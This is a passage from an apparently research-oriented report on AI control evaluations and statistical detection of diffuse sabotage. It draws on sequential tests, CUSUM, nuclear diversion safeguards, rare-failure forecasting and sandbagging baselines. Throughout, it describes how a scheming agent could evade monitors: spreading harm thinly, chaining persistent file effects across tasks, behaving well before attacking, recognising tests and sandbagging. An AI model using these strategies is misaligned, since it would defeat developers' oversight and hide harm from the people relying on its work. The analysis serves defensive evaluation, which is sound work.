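In an accumulation, the agent has no total it must reach. If it attempts n changes that would each do h units of harm, and review catches a share q of them, the expected harm is n(1 − q)h. Stopping the agent late still prevents further harm, but does not undo the harm from changes that already got through.

Better review has a smaller effect when harm accumulates with each change than when an attack needs a threshold number of changes to survive. If the catch rate rises from 50% to 75%, the expected accumulated harm from 20 attempted changes falls by half. If the attack instead needs at least ten of the 20 to survive, the same improvement cuts the agent's chance of success from 59% to 1.4%. A developer who mistakes an accumulation for a threshold could therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of a modest improvement in review.

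Many harmful changes keep doing damage until someone removes them. If two get through each week and each lasts ten weeks, about 20 are active at any time. If reviewers remove them within four weeks, the number falls to about eight. Faster removal also helps when the harm requires ten changes to be active at once, although the number would fluctuate and could still occasionally reach ten.

### An attack in a shell environment

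An action in a shell environment has preconditions, which must hold for it to work, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Two actions form a chain when the effect of one is a precondition of the other. A harmful result might require six conditions, each of which the agent can bring about with one action.

Within a single task, the agent learns immediately whether an action worked and can try again right away if it did not. The failed attempts stay in the record, but they count against the agent only if a person or program examines the record and recognises them.

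Honest work on the assigned task may also meet some of the conditions. If it meets three of the six, the agent has to add only three actions. At 80% per action, it succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 26% if it has to add all six. The three actions that belong to the task also give reviewers no reason for suspicion. An evaluator who gives the red team only tasks unrelated to the harm would therefore underestimate the risk.

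The agent can also spread the six actions over several tasks if their effects persist. For example, it might create a file in the first task that satisfies a precondition of an action in the third. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the memory of the system that performs it. The same distinction applies to attacks, because a file can satisfy a precondition whether or not the agent remembers creating it.

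Waiting between tasks is risky for the agent because somebody may overwrite a file it changed or restore an earlier version of the project. Suppose each effect has a 10% chance of disappearing in any week, and the attack takes three tasks a week apart. The first effect must last two weeks and the second must last one week, and there is a 73% chance that both do. But waiting also lets the agent put off a difficult step until a more suitable task comes along.

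A developer could break many of these chains by deleting everything left over at the end of each task. But it cannot delete the finished work, because producing that work was the purpose of the task. In the calendar program, both harmful edits were part of the work requested in the tickets, so deleting leftover files would have removed neither.

Persistent state also makes thresholds and accumulations easier to hide. If the calendar agent made twenty harmful attempts within one ticket, they would be half of its forty actions. Spread over a week of 25 tickets, the same twenty attempts would be 2% of its actions and average fewer than one per ticket, but the surviving changes would still add up in the program's files.

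Evaluators have few ready-made tests for harm that combines separate actions. Chen and colleagues found that most benchmarks score each task independently, and that fewer than a dozen papers in their survey build benchmarks for what carries over from one task to the next. Those benchmarks mostly measure whether agents learn from experience, so evaluators would have to adapt them to measure harm.

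### Distinguishing sabotage from ordinary error

In incremental sabotage, an agent makes many small changes, chosen for the harm they will do. Honest agents also leave small faults that add up, but these result from the limits of their ability. A single fault is weak evidence of either sabotage or error, so evaluators have to compare many faults or repeat the work under different conditions to tell which occurred.

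One difference is whether the errors point in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which recurs each time the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from run to run. Models generally attempted each question at least 30 times, on tests that included scientific questions and programming tasks. Variance made up a larger share of their error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

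If honest errors on long tasks mostly fall in random directions, consistent errors in one direction should stand out. Suppose each error raises or lowers an estimate by one unit. A hundred random errors would typically leave the estimate about ten units off, because most of them cancel out. A hundred errors in the same direction would leave it 100 units off. Faults in software rarely cancel out, so for code the evaluator would have to compare the number and severity of faults with those of an honest agent on the same tasks.

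Consistent errors do not prove sabotage, because a model with a mistaken belief will also show bias, repeating the same mistake in every run. The method also requires a known correct answer, which is often missing in the long, open-ended tasks where sabotage would be hardest to notice.

The location of the faults can provide further evidence. If 5% of a program's code affects security and an agent has left 40 faults, about two should fall in that code by chance. Twelve would need an explanation, though it might be innocent, since security code may be harder to write. Evaluators therefore again need to compare the result with that of an honest agent working on the same program. Faults that fit together are more suspicious, for example when several each create a condition that one harmful result requires.

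The timing of errors is a poor guide to whether they are deliberate, because accidental errors also cluster. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, gave them all the facts and instructions they needed, and inserted mistakes into the record of their earlier answers. Models were less accurate at the hundredth turn when the record contained more mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* likewise found that agents rarely recovered after an error.

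The experiment also suggests a way to investigate a cluster of faults. An evaluator could correct the early mistakes in the agent's record and let the agent continue. If the later faults became rarer, the early mistakes had probably helped to cause them. If they continued at the same rate and in the same places, the evaluator would need another explanation, such as sabotage or a difficult part of the task. Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before answering were not affected by their own earlier mistakes. If that is also true of agents on real projects, earlier mistakes would be a less plausible explanation for a cluster of faults from such a model.

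## What many weak signs prove: detection over a sequence of actions

A single fault in an agent's work is weak evidence of sabotage, but many such faults together can be strong evidence. The number needed depends on how much more often a hostile agent would produce them than an honest one. Statisticians call this ratio the likelihood ratio, and since the 1940s they have used it to test when a sequence of observations is conclusive.

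### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a sign is the probability of seeing it if the agent is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent is honest:

LR = P(sign | hostile) / P(sign | honest)

Suppose a hostile agent skips a relevant test after 6% of its edits to a program, and an honest agent does so after 4%, so a skipped test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An evaluator can estimate the two percentages from red-team runs and ordinary runs. But a red team with a different strategy would leave different signs.

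The likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. Signs are independent if seeing one does not change the probability of the next, either for an honest agent or for a hostile one. Ten independent signs with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024. Statisticians usually take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

ln LR(total) = ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + … + ln LRₙ

A sign of hostility adds to the total, and a sign of honesty subtracts from it. Each time the agent runs the test, the ratio is 94/96, or about 0.98, and the agent runs the test far more often than it skips it. Over 100 edits, a hostile agent would typically skip six tests and run 94. The ratio for all 100 edits is 1.6, whereas counting only the skipped tests would wrongly give 11. The ratio would take about 1,500 edits to reach 1,000.

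### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a test for industrial quality control that lets inspectors stop as soon as the evidence is clear. To apply the test to an agent, the tester keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratios. The tester concludes that the agent is hostile if the total reaches an upper limit, or honest if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise looks at another action.

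The limits depend on the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β that the tester is willing to accept:

upper limit ≈ ln((1 − β) / α)

lower limit ≈ ln(β / (1 − α))

The upper limit follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio. Any sequence of actions that reaches it is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable from a hostile agent as from an honest one. A hostile agent reaches the limit with probability 1 − β, so an honest agent reaches it with probability at most α.

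At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the limits correspond to likelihood ratios of about 900 and 0.1, whose natural logarithms are 6.8 and −2.3. A single action with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 adds 6.9, which is enough by itself to cross the upper limit. An agent copying its own weights to an outside server might well be evidence that strong.

Detection takes much longer when each action gives only weak evidence. Suppose reviewers give every action a suspicion score, and the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for honest and hostile agents, but a hostile agent's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. A shift of d standard deviations raises a hostile agent's total log-likelihood ratio by an average of d²/2 per action, which is 0.005 here. For a hostile agent, the test ends with the total near 6.8 in 90% of cases and near −2.3 in the other 10%, so the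 average final total is about 5.9. At 0.005 per action, the test takes about 1,180 actions on average.

| Shift per action, in standard deviations | Average actions to a verdict, hostile agent | Average actions to a verdict, honest agent | Actions needed if the number is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 18 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 1,180 | 460 | 1,910 |
| 0.02 | 29,500 | 11,500 | 47,800 |

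Halving the shift quadruples the number of actions needed to detect it. The last row could describe an agent that does harm in one action out of 50, where each harmful action raises the score by a full standard deviation. Defenders who knew which actions to check would need only about a dozen harmful ones. Without that knowledge, a test of the average score would need 29,500 actions, or about 30 weeks of the calendar agent's work. A test that also looked for an excess of high scores would be somewhat faster.

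### False alarms over many actions

Defenders could instead judge every action separately and raise an alarm whenever one looks suspicious enough. If this check has a 1% false-alarm rate per action, an honest agent has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of completing 200 actions without an alarm, so the check would flag 87% of honest trajectories of that length.

To flag only 1% of those trajectories, the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per action, or one in 20,000. This stricter standard lowers the chance of catching a harmful action that raises the score by five standard deviations from 99.6% to 87%. For an action that raises the score by only one standard deviation, the chance falls from 9% to 0.2%. A check of single actions can therefore still work against a concentrated threat when its false-alarm rate is too low for it to be much use against a diffuse one.

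The chance that an honest agent's running likelihood ratio will ever reach 900 is at most one in 900, no matter how many actions the agent takes. An ordinary significance test has no such guarantee if the tester repeats it after every action. Every honest agent would eventually exceed a fixed cut-off, such as two standard deviations, through random variation.

### Base rates

Even when false alarms are rare, most alarms may be false. How likely an agent is to be hostile after an alarm also depends on how likely it was beforehand:

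odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

Suppose one agent in 10,000 is hostile. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the odds that an agent is hostile from 1:9,999 to about 1:10, or a 9% probability. For example, if a sign appears in every hostile agent and in one honest agent in 1,000, then among 10,000 agents it will appear in the one hostile agent and about ten honest ones. When the agents are copies of a single model, they may all be hostile or all be honest. The starting odds then apply to the model, and evidence from different copies can be combined.

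To be 99% sure that an agent is hostile, starting from a prior probability of one in 10,000, a developer would need a likelihood ratio of about 990,000. Its natural logarithm is 13.8, twice that of 1,000. If hostile and honest actions differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, a hostile agent would take about 2,760 actions on average to produce that much evidence.

A 9% probability is still 900 times the starting figure. That would justify having someone repeat the agent's work or read its records, but it would be a poor reason to abandon the model.

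In a control evaluation, the agent is assumed to be hostile, so the base rate does not affect the share of attacks that a test detects. But outside the evaluation, it affects how people respond to alarms. If ten alarms out of eleven are false, staff may get used to dismissing them. An evaluator who assumes that every alarm leads to a shutdown would then overestimate how well the safeguards work.

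### The square-root relation

An agent can make each harmful action less suspicious by doing less harm with it, and make up the difference with more actions. Suppose it takes n actions, and each raises the suspicion score by δ standard deviations. The total score rises by nδ. The random variation in the total grows only with √n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The total therefore stands out from the random variation by

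D = nδ / √n = δ√n

To keep its chance of detection constant, the agent has to keep D at some fixed value c, which means that δ can be no larger than c/√n. If the harm from an action is proportional to δ, the total harm is proportional to

nδ = c√n

At a fixed level of detectability, total hidden harm therefore grows only with the square root of the number of actions. If c is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a test of the total score detects the agent about 2% of the time. Let one unit of harm be the amount that raises a single action's score by one standard deviation. At that detection rate, the agent could do 10 units of harm over 100 actions and 100 units over 10,000.

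The relation also holds if the agent varies how often it does harm rather than how much harm each action does. If every harmful action raises the score by one standard deviation, the agent could hide ten of them among 100 actions, or 100 among 10,000.

Information theorists have found the same pattern in hidden messages. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) reports that the longest message a sender can transmit reliably and covertly scales with the square root of the number of channel uses. Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings also has a square root, but it comes from retraining and does not depend on detection.

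The square root slows an attacker down but does not limit the harm. If a catastrophe required 100 units, the calendar agent would need 10,000 actions, or ten weeks. If it required 1,000 units, the agent would need a million actions, or about 19 years. A thousand copies of the agent would complete the million actions in one week.

### What the relation requires

To use the total score, defenders have to know how honest agents score, how the errors in the scores depend on one another, and which records belong together. Harm also has to affect the scores. If a type of harm leaves them unchanged, an agent can do it in every action, and the total harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, n.

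Defenders usually have to estimate the honest average from a sample, and collecting more data about the suspected agent doesn't reduce the error in that estimate. With only 1,000 honest actions to compare with and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they can detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at most 53% of the time, however many of the agent's actions they examine.

The baseline may also be wrong because it comes from easier tasks or an older model. Suppose an honest agent's scores on its current work average a tenth of a standard deviation above the baseline. After 1,000 actions, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag this agent 53% of the time. Defenders can raise the expected average to allow for such differences, but a hostile agent gets the same allowance. An allowance of 0.05 standard deviations per action would total 500 units over 10,000 actions, five times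 the 100 units in the earlier example.

Correlated errors make the total less informative. Suppose the scores of any two actions in a trajectory have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because an unusual task makes every action look slightly suspicious. A thousand such scores carry only as much information about the average as 91 independent ones, and even an unlimited number carry no more than 100. With a thousand scores, defenders who assumed independence and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would get one of about 18%. This is a realistic concern because Sinha and colleagues found that agents' mistakes do cluster.

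Defenders can allow for dependence between errors if they know its form. The false-alarm rate will then be correct, but they will still be less likely to detect the attack than if the errors were independent.

If defenders can't link an agent's records, they have to judge each trajectory separately. If the calendar agent raises its scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, a single test of all 1,000 of its actions in a week detects it 53% of the time, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Testing the week's 25 trajectories separately, with the same false-alarm rate for the whole week, detects it about 1% of the time.

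Linking the wrong records also weakens the test. If the defenders combine the hostile agent's records for the week with those of nine honest agents, the shift in the total stays the same but the random variation grows by a factor of √10. The detection rate then falls from 53% to about 2%.

### A change that starts at an unknown time

Wald's test assumes that the agent is either hostile from the first action or never hostile. With a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the test clears an honest agent after about 460 actions on average. An agent that behaved well for its first 1,000 actions would therefore probably pass, and could start doing harm afterwards.

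In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a test for changes that start at an unknown time. It is known as the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It adds log likelihood ratios as Wald's test does, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln LRₜ)

The tester raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit. The reset prevents a long record of good behaviour from hiding a recent change. Without it, 10,000 honest actions would lower the total by about 50, and a hostile agent could take another 10,000 actions before the total returned to zero.

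Because the test runs indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains that Page therefore measured the average number of observations before a false alarm and the average number before detection. For detection, he assumed the change was present from the start. In 1971, Gary Lorden extended the analysis to changes that start at the worst possible time. He showed that a limit of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm, and that Page's test comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the test is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any permitted rate of false alarms.

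Suppose a developer wants an average of at least a million actions between false alarms. Lorden's formula gives a limit of 13.8, and detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would then take roughly 2,700 actions. That limit is higher than necessary for such a small shift. A limit of about 8.4 would give the same false alarm rate and detect the shift after about 1,500 actions, or a week and a half of the calendar agent's work. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 460 actions to the delay. But at one false alarm per million actions, a thousand agents would together still produce about one every week.

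The delay depends heavily on the size of the change, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes. The tester must choose in advance what size of shift to look for. A test designed for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually take far longer to detect a shift less than half that size, because the total would tend to fall rather than rise. A test designed for smaller shifts, however, takes longer to detect larger ones.

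Low average delay is also the wrong goal when the harm ends quickly. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may be unsuitable when a change lasts a limited time and late detection is very costly. For example, an agent might do harm over 500 actions and then stop. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the total by only about 2.5, well short of 8.4, so the test would probably miss the attack. If an attack can finish early, an evaluator should measure the probability of detection before a deadline instead of the average delay.

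In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to observations that depend on one another. His results still use likelihood ratios, so the tester needs a model of that dependence under honest and hostile conditions.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with both concentrated and diffuse threats. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines abrupt diversion as the removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action. In protracted diversion, a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two stocktakings. To meet the agency's inspection goal, inspectors check periodically during the year for abrupt diversion, and they check the whole balance period for the loss of a significant quantity by any route.

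The quantities depend on the material, and the time goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The goals in the table come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which allowed longer time goals in states where the agency had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal (2001) |
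|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

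To look for protracted diversion, inspectors compare the stock that the records predict with the stock that the plant measures. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

In plants that handle nuclear material as powders and liquids, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. A state might therefore remove material and hope that the loss would pass for measurement error.

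The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg in a year, the standard deviation would be 80 kg, and a loss of 8 kg (one significant quantity) would shift the balance by a tenth of that. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the annual balance would detect that loss about 6% of the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

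More frequent balances help most against abrupt diversion. Suppose the same plant closed its balance every month, with an independent 1% error each time. An 8 kg loss in one month would shift that month's balance by 1.2 standard deviations instead of 0.1. The same loss spread evenly over the year would produce a combined shift of only 0.35. If the errors all came from the same badly calibrated instrument, the gradual loss would still produce a shift of only 0.1, because repeating a measurement does not reduce a constant error.

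A single test can fall well short of what inspectors need. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) proposes a test that counts antineutrinos, which are particles that a reactor emits. The test could detect a net loss of 73 kg of plutonium from the reactor core within 90 days, with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, but the inspection goal for that period is 8 kg. According to the paper, the IAEA's other measuring devices do not meet the goal by themselves either, and inspectors use them together.

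Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, proposed a sequential test to detect whether an enrichment plant is secretly diverting highly enriched uranium. The test learns the normal patterns in several kinds of data, compares each new set of observations with them, and raises an alarm when the deviation becomes significant. They evaluated it in simulations.

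IAEA inspectors supplement accounting with seals and cameras, which can show that somebody opened a container even if the missing amount is too small to measure. They investigate a statistical alarm before concluding that material was diverted, because the discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The agency keeps the false-alarm rate low to limit the number of these investigations. Its 2001 glossary set the rate at 5% or less, and its 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example.

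### Where the nuclear parallel fails

The parallel is weakest in measurement. Plutonium can be weighed, and apart from small, predictable losses such as radioactive decay, whatever enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. Inspectors can therefore look for a loss without knowing how it happened. Harm from an agent's actions has no common unit, and developers have no equivalent inventory check to show how much harm they have missed.

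Inspectors also know roughly how much material a weapon requires. Developers have no comparable figure for harmful changes, so they can't easily say how small a shift their tests need to detect. They also know less than inspectors about normal variation. A plant can calibrate its instruments with samples of known composition, and its processes may stay much the same for years. An agent's model and tasks can change within weeks, and each change may require a new baseline.

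Inspectors also have days or months to respond, because a state that has diverted nuclear material still has to convert it for use in a weapon. Some harm from an agent, such as the theft of its weights, happens without such a delay.

The IAEA also relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting nuclear material. A developer could not assume that this risk would deter a hostile model, because the model might have little to lose or might not respond to threats.

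Developers can often restore the files to their state before a task and run the agent on it many times, and they can give the same task to other models. Nuclear inspectors don't have this advantage, because a plant can't repeat last year's production to show whether the same loss would occur again. Repeated runs reduce random variation and help establish what is normal for that task, but they can't remove a bias that affects every run.

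## What a test can show about rare catastrophes and about frequent small harms

Defenders can keep collecting evidence while an agent is working, but a developer deciding whether to deploy it has only a limited number of test runs. A few thousand runs are usually far too few to estimate how often a rare catastrophe would happen. They may be enough to measure small, frequent harms, provided the evaluator knows how well an honest model would have done.

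### No failures in 3,000 runs

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero, or it could be slightly too low to have shown up. At a failure rate of p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for judging reports of operations without complications, as long as the sample has more than 30 patients.

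For 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures over a million tasks. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a million tasks, the evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure.

The figure of 1,000 is a limit, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such bounds can give bad results when people use them in later calculations. For example, if a developer tests an old model 3,000 times and a much safer new one 300 times, and neither fails, the bounds on their failure rates are 0.1% and 1%. A developer who chose the model with the lower bound would keep the more dangerous one. The paper recommends using all available information about the risk, including what was known before the test.

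### Why sampling ordinary behaviour is not enough

The amount of random testing needed to find rare failures was already a problem for simpler systems. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

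Uesato and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. Testing the positions it picked revealed failures in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing, and in 198 times fewer in a driving simulator. The method relies on the earlier versions failing in ways similar to the final one.

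The rule of three assumes that a model is as likely to fail in a test as in a real task, but a scheming model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model attacked only when it believed the situation was real, 3,000 recognisable tests would provide almost no evidence of how often it would attack.

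More realistic tests can reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had a new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these records as tests. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

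Even a perfectly realistic sample can miss a rare event if the sample is too small. OpenAI estimates that its method can detect failures that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming.

Control evaluators instruct a model to attack so that they don't have to wait for a rare attack. Every run then contains an attempt, and they measure how often the attempts succeed. The developer in the earlier example could tolerate a 1% failure rate against a scheming model, and 300 attacks without a success would be enough to support that figure. A developer who could tolerate only 0.1% would need 3,000.

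These bounds apply only to attackers that resemble the red team. If all 300 attempts use the same plan, they show that this plan rarely works, but a better plan might work every time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of automated red-teaming, which finds inputs that make a model fail but does not show how likely those failures are in ordinary use. A control evaluation does not need that probability because it assumes the model will attack.

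### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Some researchers have tried to predict rare failures without triggering them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how close a model comes to failing on each input. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request that it refuses a thousand times may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

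ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with the probability. S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, ln S(ψ) falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest score in a much larger deployment.

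Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer could then expect at least one request in 100,000 to have a real chance of success, even though every request in the test almost always failed.

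Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

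A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

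They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the harmful choice the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

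Later work has focused on the method's assumptions and the resources it requires. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. The paper showed that a forecast can be badly wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100, and the scores of ordinary prompts may not provide any information about those 100.

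Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy was to train the model so that its worst failures became easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They caution that training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, since a model may learn to lower it without becoming safer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the model directly would need. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Their experiments also show that testing each request only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful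 requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts per request.

Eshra and colleagues instead worked through a series of increasingly severe outcomes and multiplied the probabilities of each step. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates apply to an artificial set of prompts, and they advise against treating them as rates in real use.

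All these methods are better suited to accidental failures than to a model waiting for an opportunity. Forecasting depends on near misses, and a scheming model might have none. It could give the safe answer every time until it met a task that let it disable its monitoring, the rare kind of input that Schwarzer and Niekum describe. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt to the model or changes in the kind of input.

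The method could still be useful inside a control evaluation. An evaluator could score each of the red team's attacks by how close it came to passing the checks, then use the first few hundred scores to forecast the highest score among 10,000 attacks. This might reveal a weakness before any attack succeeded, but the forecast would fail if a later attack used a new idea.

### Measuring a small average loss

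For a diffuse threat, the evaluator measures the average quality of the agent's work and compares it with an honest baseline, the quality that the same work would have had without sabotage. The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the loss, δ, and on how much quality varies from task to task, measured by the standard deviation, σ. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a formula that is easy to remember:

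tasks per group ≈ 16σ²/δ²

With this many tasks, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting the loss at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 16 comes from the random error in the difference between two averages, which has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n) for n tasks per group. The loss has to be about 2.8 times this standard deviation, which is the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. Solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8² ≈ 16.

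| Loss, in standard deviations | Tasks per group, 80% chance of detection | Tasks per group, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 525 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,400 |

If an agent's success rate fell from 50% to 45%, a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation, an evaluator would need about 1,600 tasks per group to detect it. The calendar agent would take 64 weeks to close 1,600 tickets, though ten copies could do it in less than seven. An evaluator who tests only for a drop, rather than a change in either direction, needs about 1,250 tasks per group.

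Giving both groups the same tasks can reduce the sample needed much further. Some tasks are hard for any agent, and comparing two attempts at the same task removes that source of variation. If the scores of the two attempts correlate at 0.75, about 400 tasks are enough, with each agent doing each task once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this question-by-question comparison of models.

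Related tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the two agents work on different projects, with 40 tasks from each project, and scores within a project have a correlation of 0.05. Then 1,600 tasks provide about as much information as 540 unrelated ones. Running the same task many times does not solve this either. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error.

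If the test is too small, finding no significant difference means little. With 100 tasks per group, an evaluator would detect a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation only about one time in ten. Even if the two averages came out equal, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would extend 0.28 standard deviations either side of zero, compared with 0.07 for 1,600 tasks per group. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a loss would be unacceptable, and count the test as a pass only if the whole confidence interval lies below that loss.

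### The problem of the honest baseline

To get a baseline for a red-team test, the evaluator gives the same model the same tasks twice, once with instructions to do harm and once without. The difference in performance measures how much harm the red team did despite the safeguards, as long as the model does its best in the baseline runs. If it secretly underperforms by 0.3 standard deviations in those runs and by 0.4 when told to do harm, the evaluator will measure a loss of only 0.1.

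Outside the test, the developer has no honest copy to compare with a model that may be sandbagging. The developer could use the previous model as a baseline, but developers usually deploy a new model because they expect it to be better. If the new model could outperform the old one by half a standard deviation, it could hold back that entire improvement without falling below the baseline, and the developer would probably conclude that training had been disappointing.

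For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Their forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecasts were better in eight of those. The old rates were thus a good guide where little had changed, but a developer cannot know in advance which rates will change. Rates also typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

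Human experts could provide a baseline that does not depend on any model, but if each task took two hours, 1,600 tasks would take one person 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of work. If the model is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, human performance is also a poor guide to what the model could have done.

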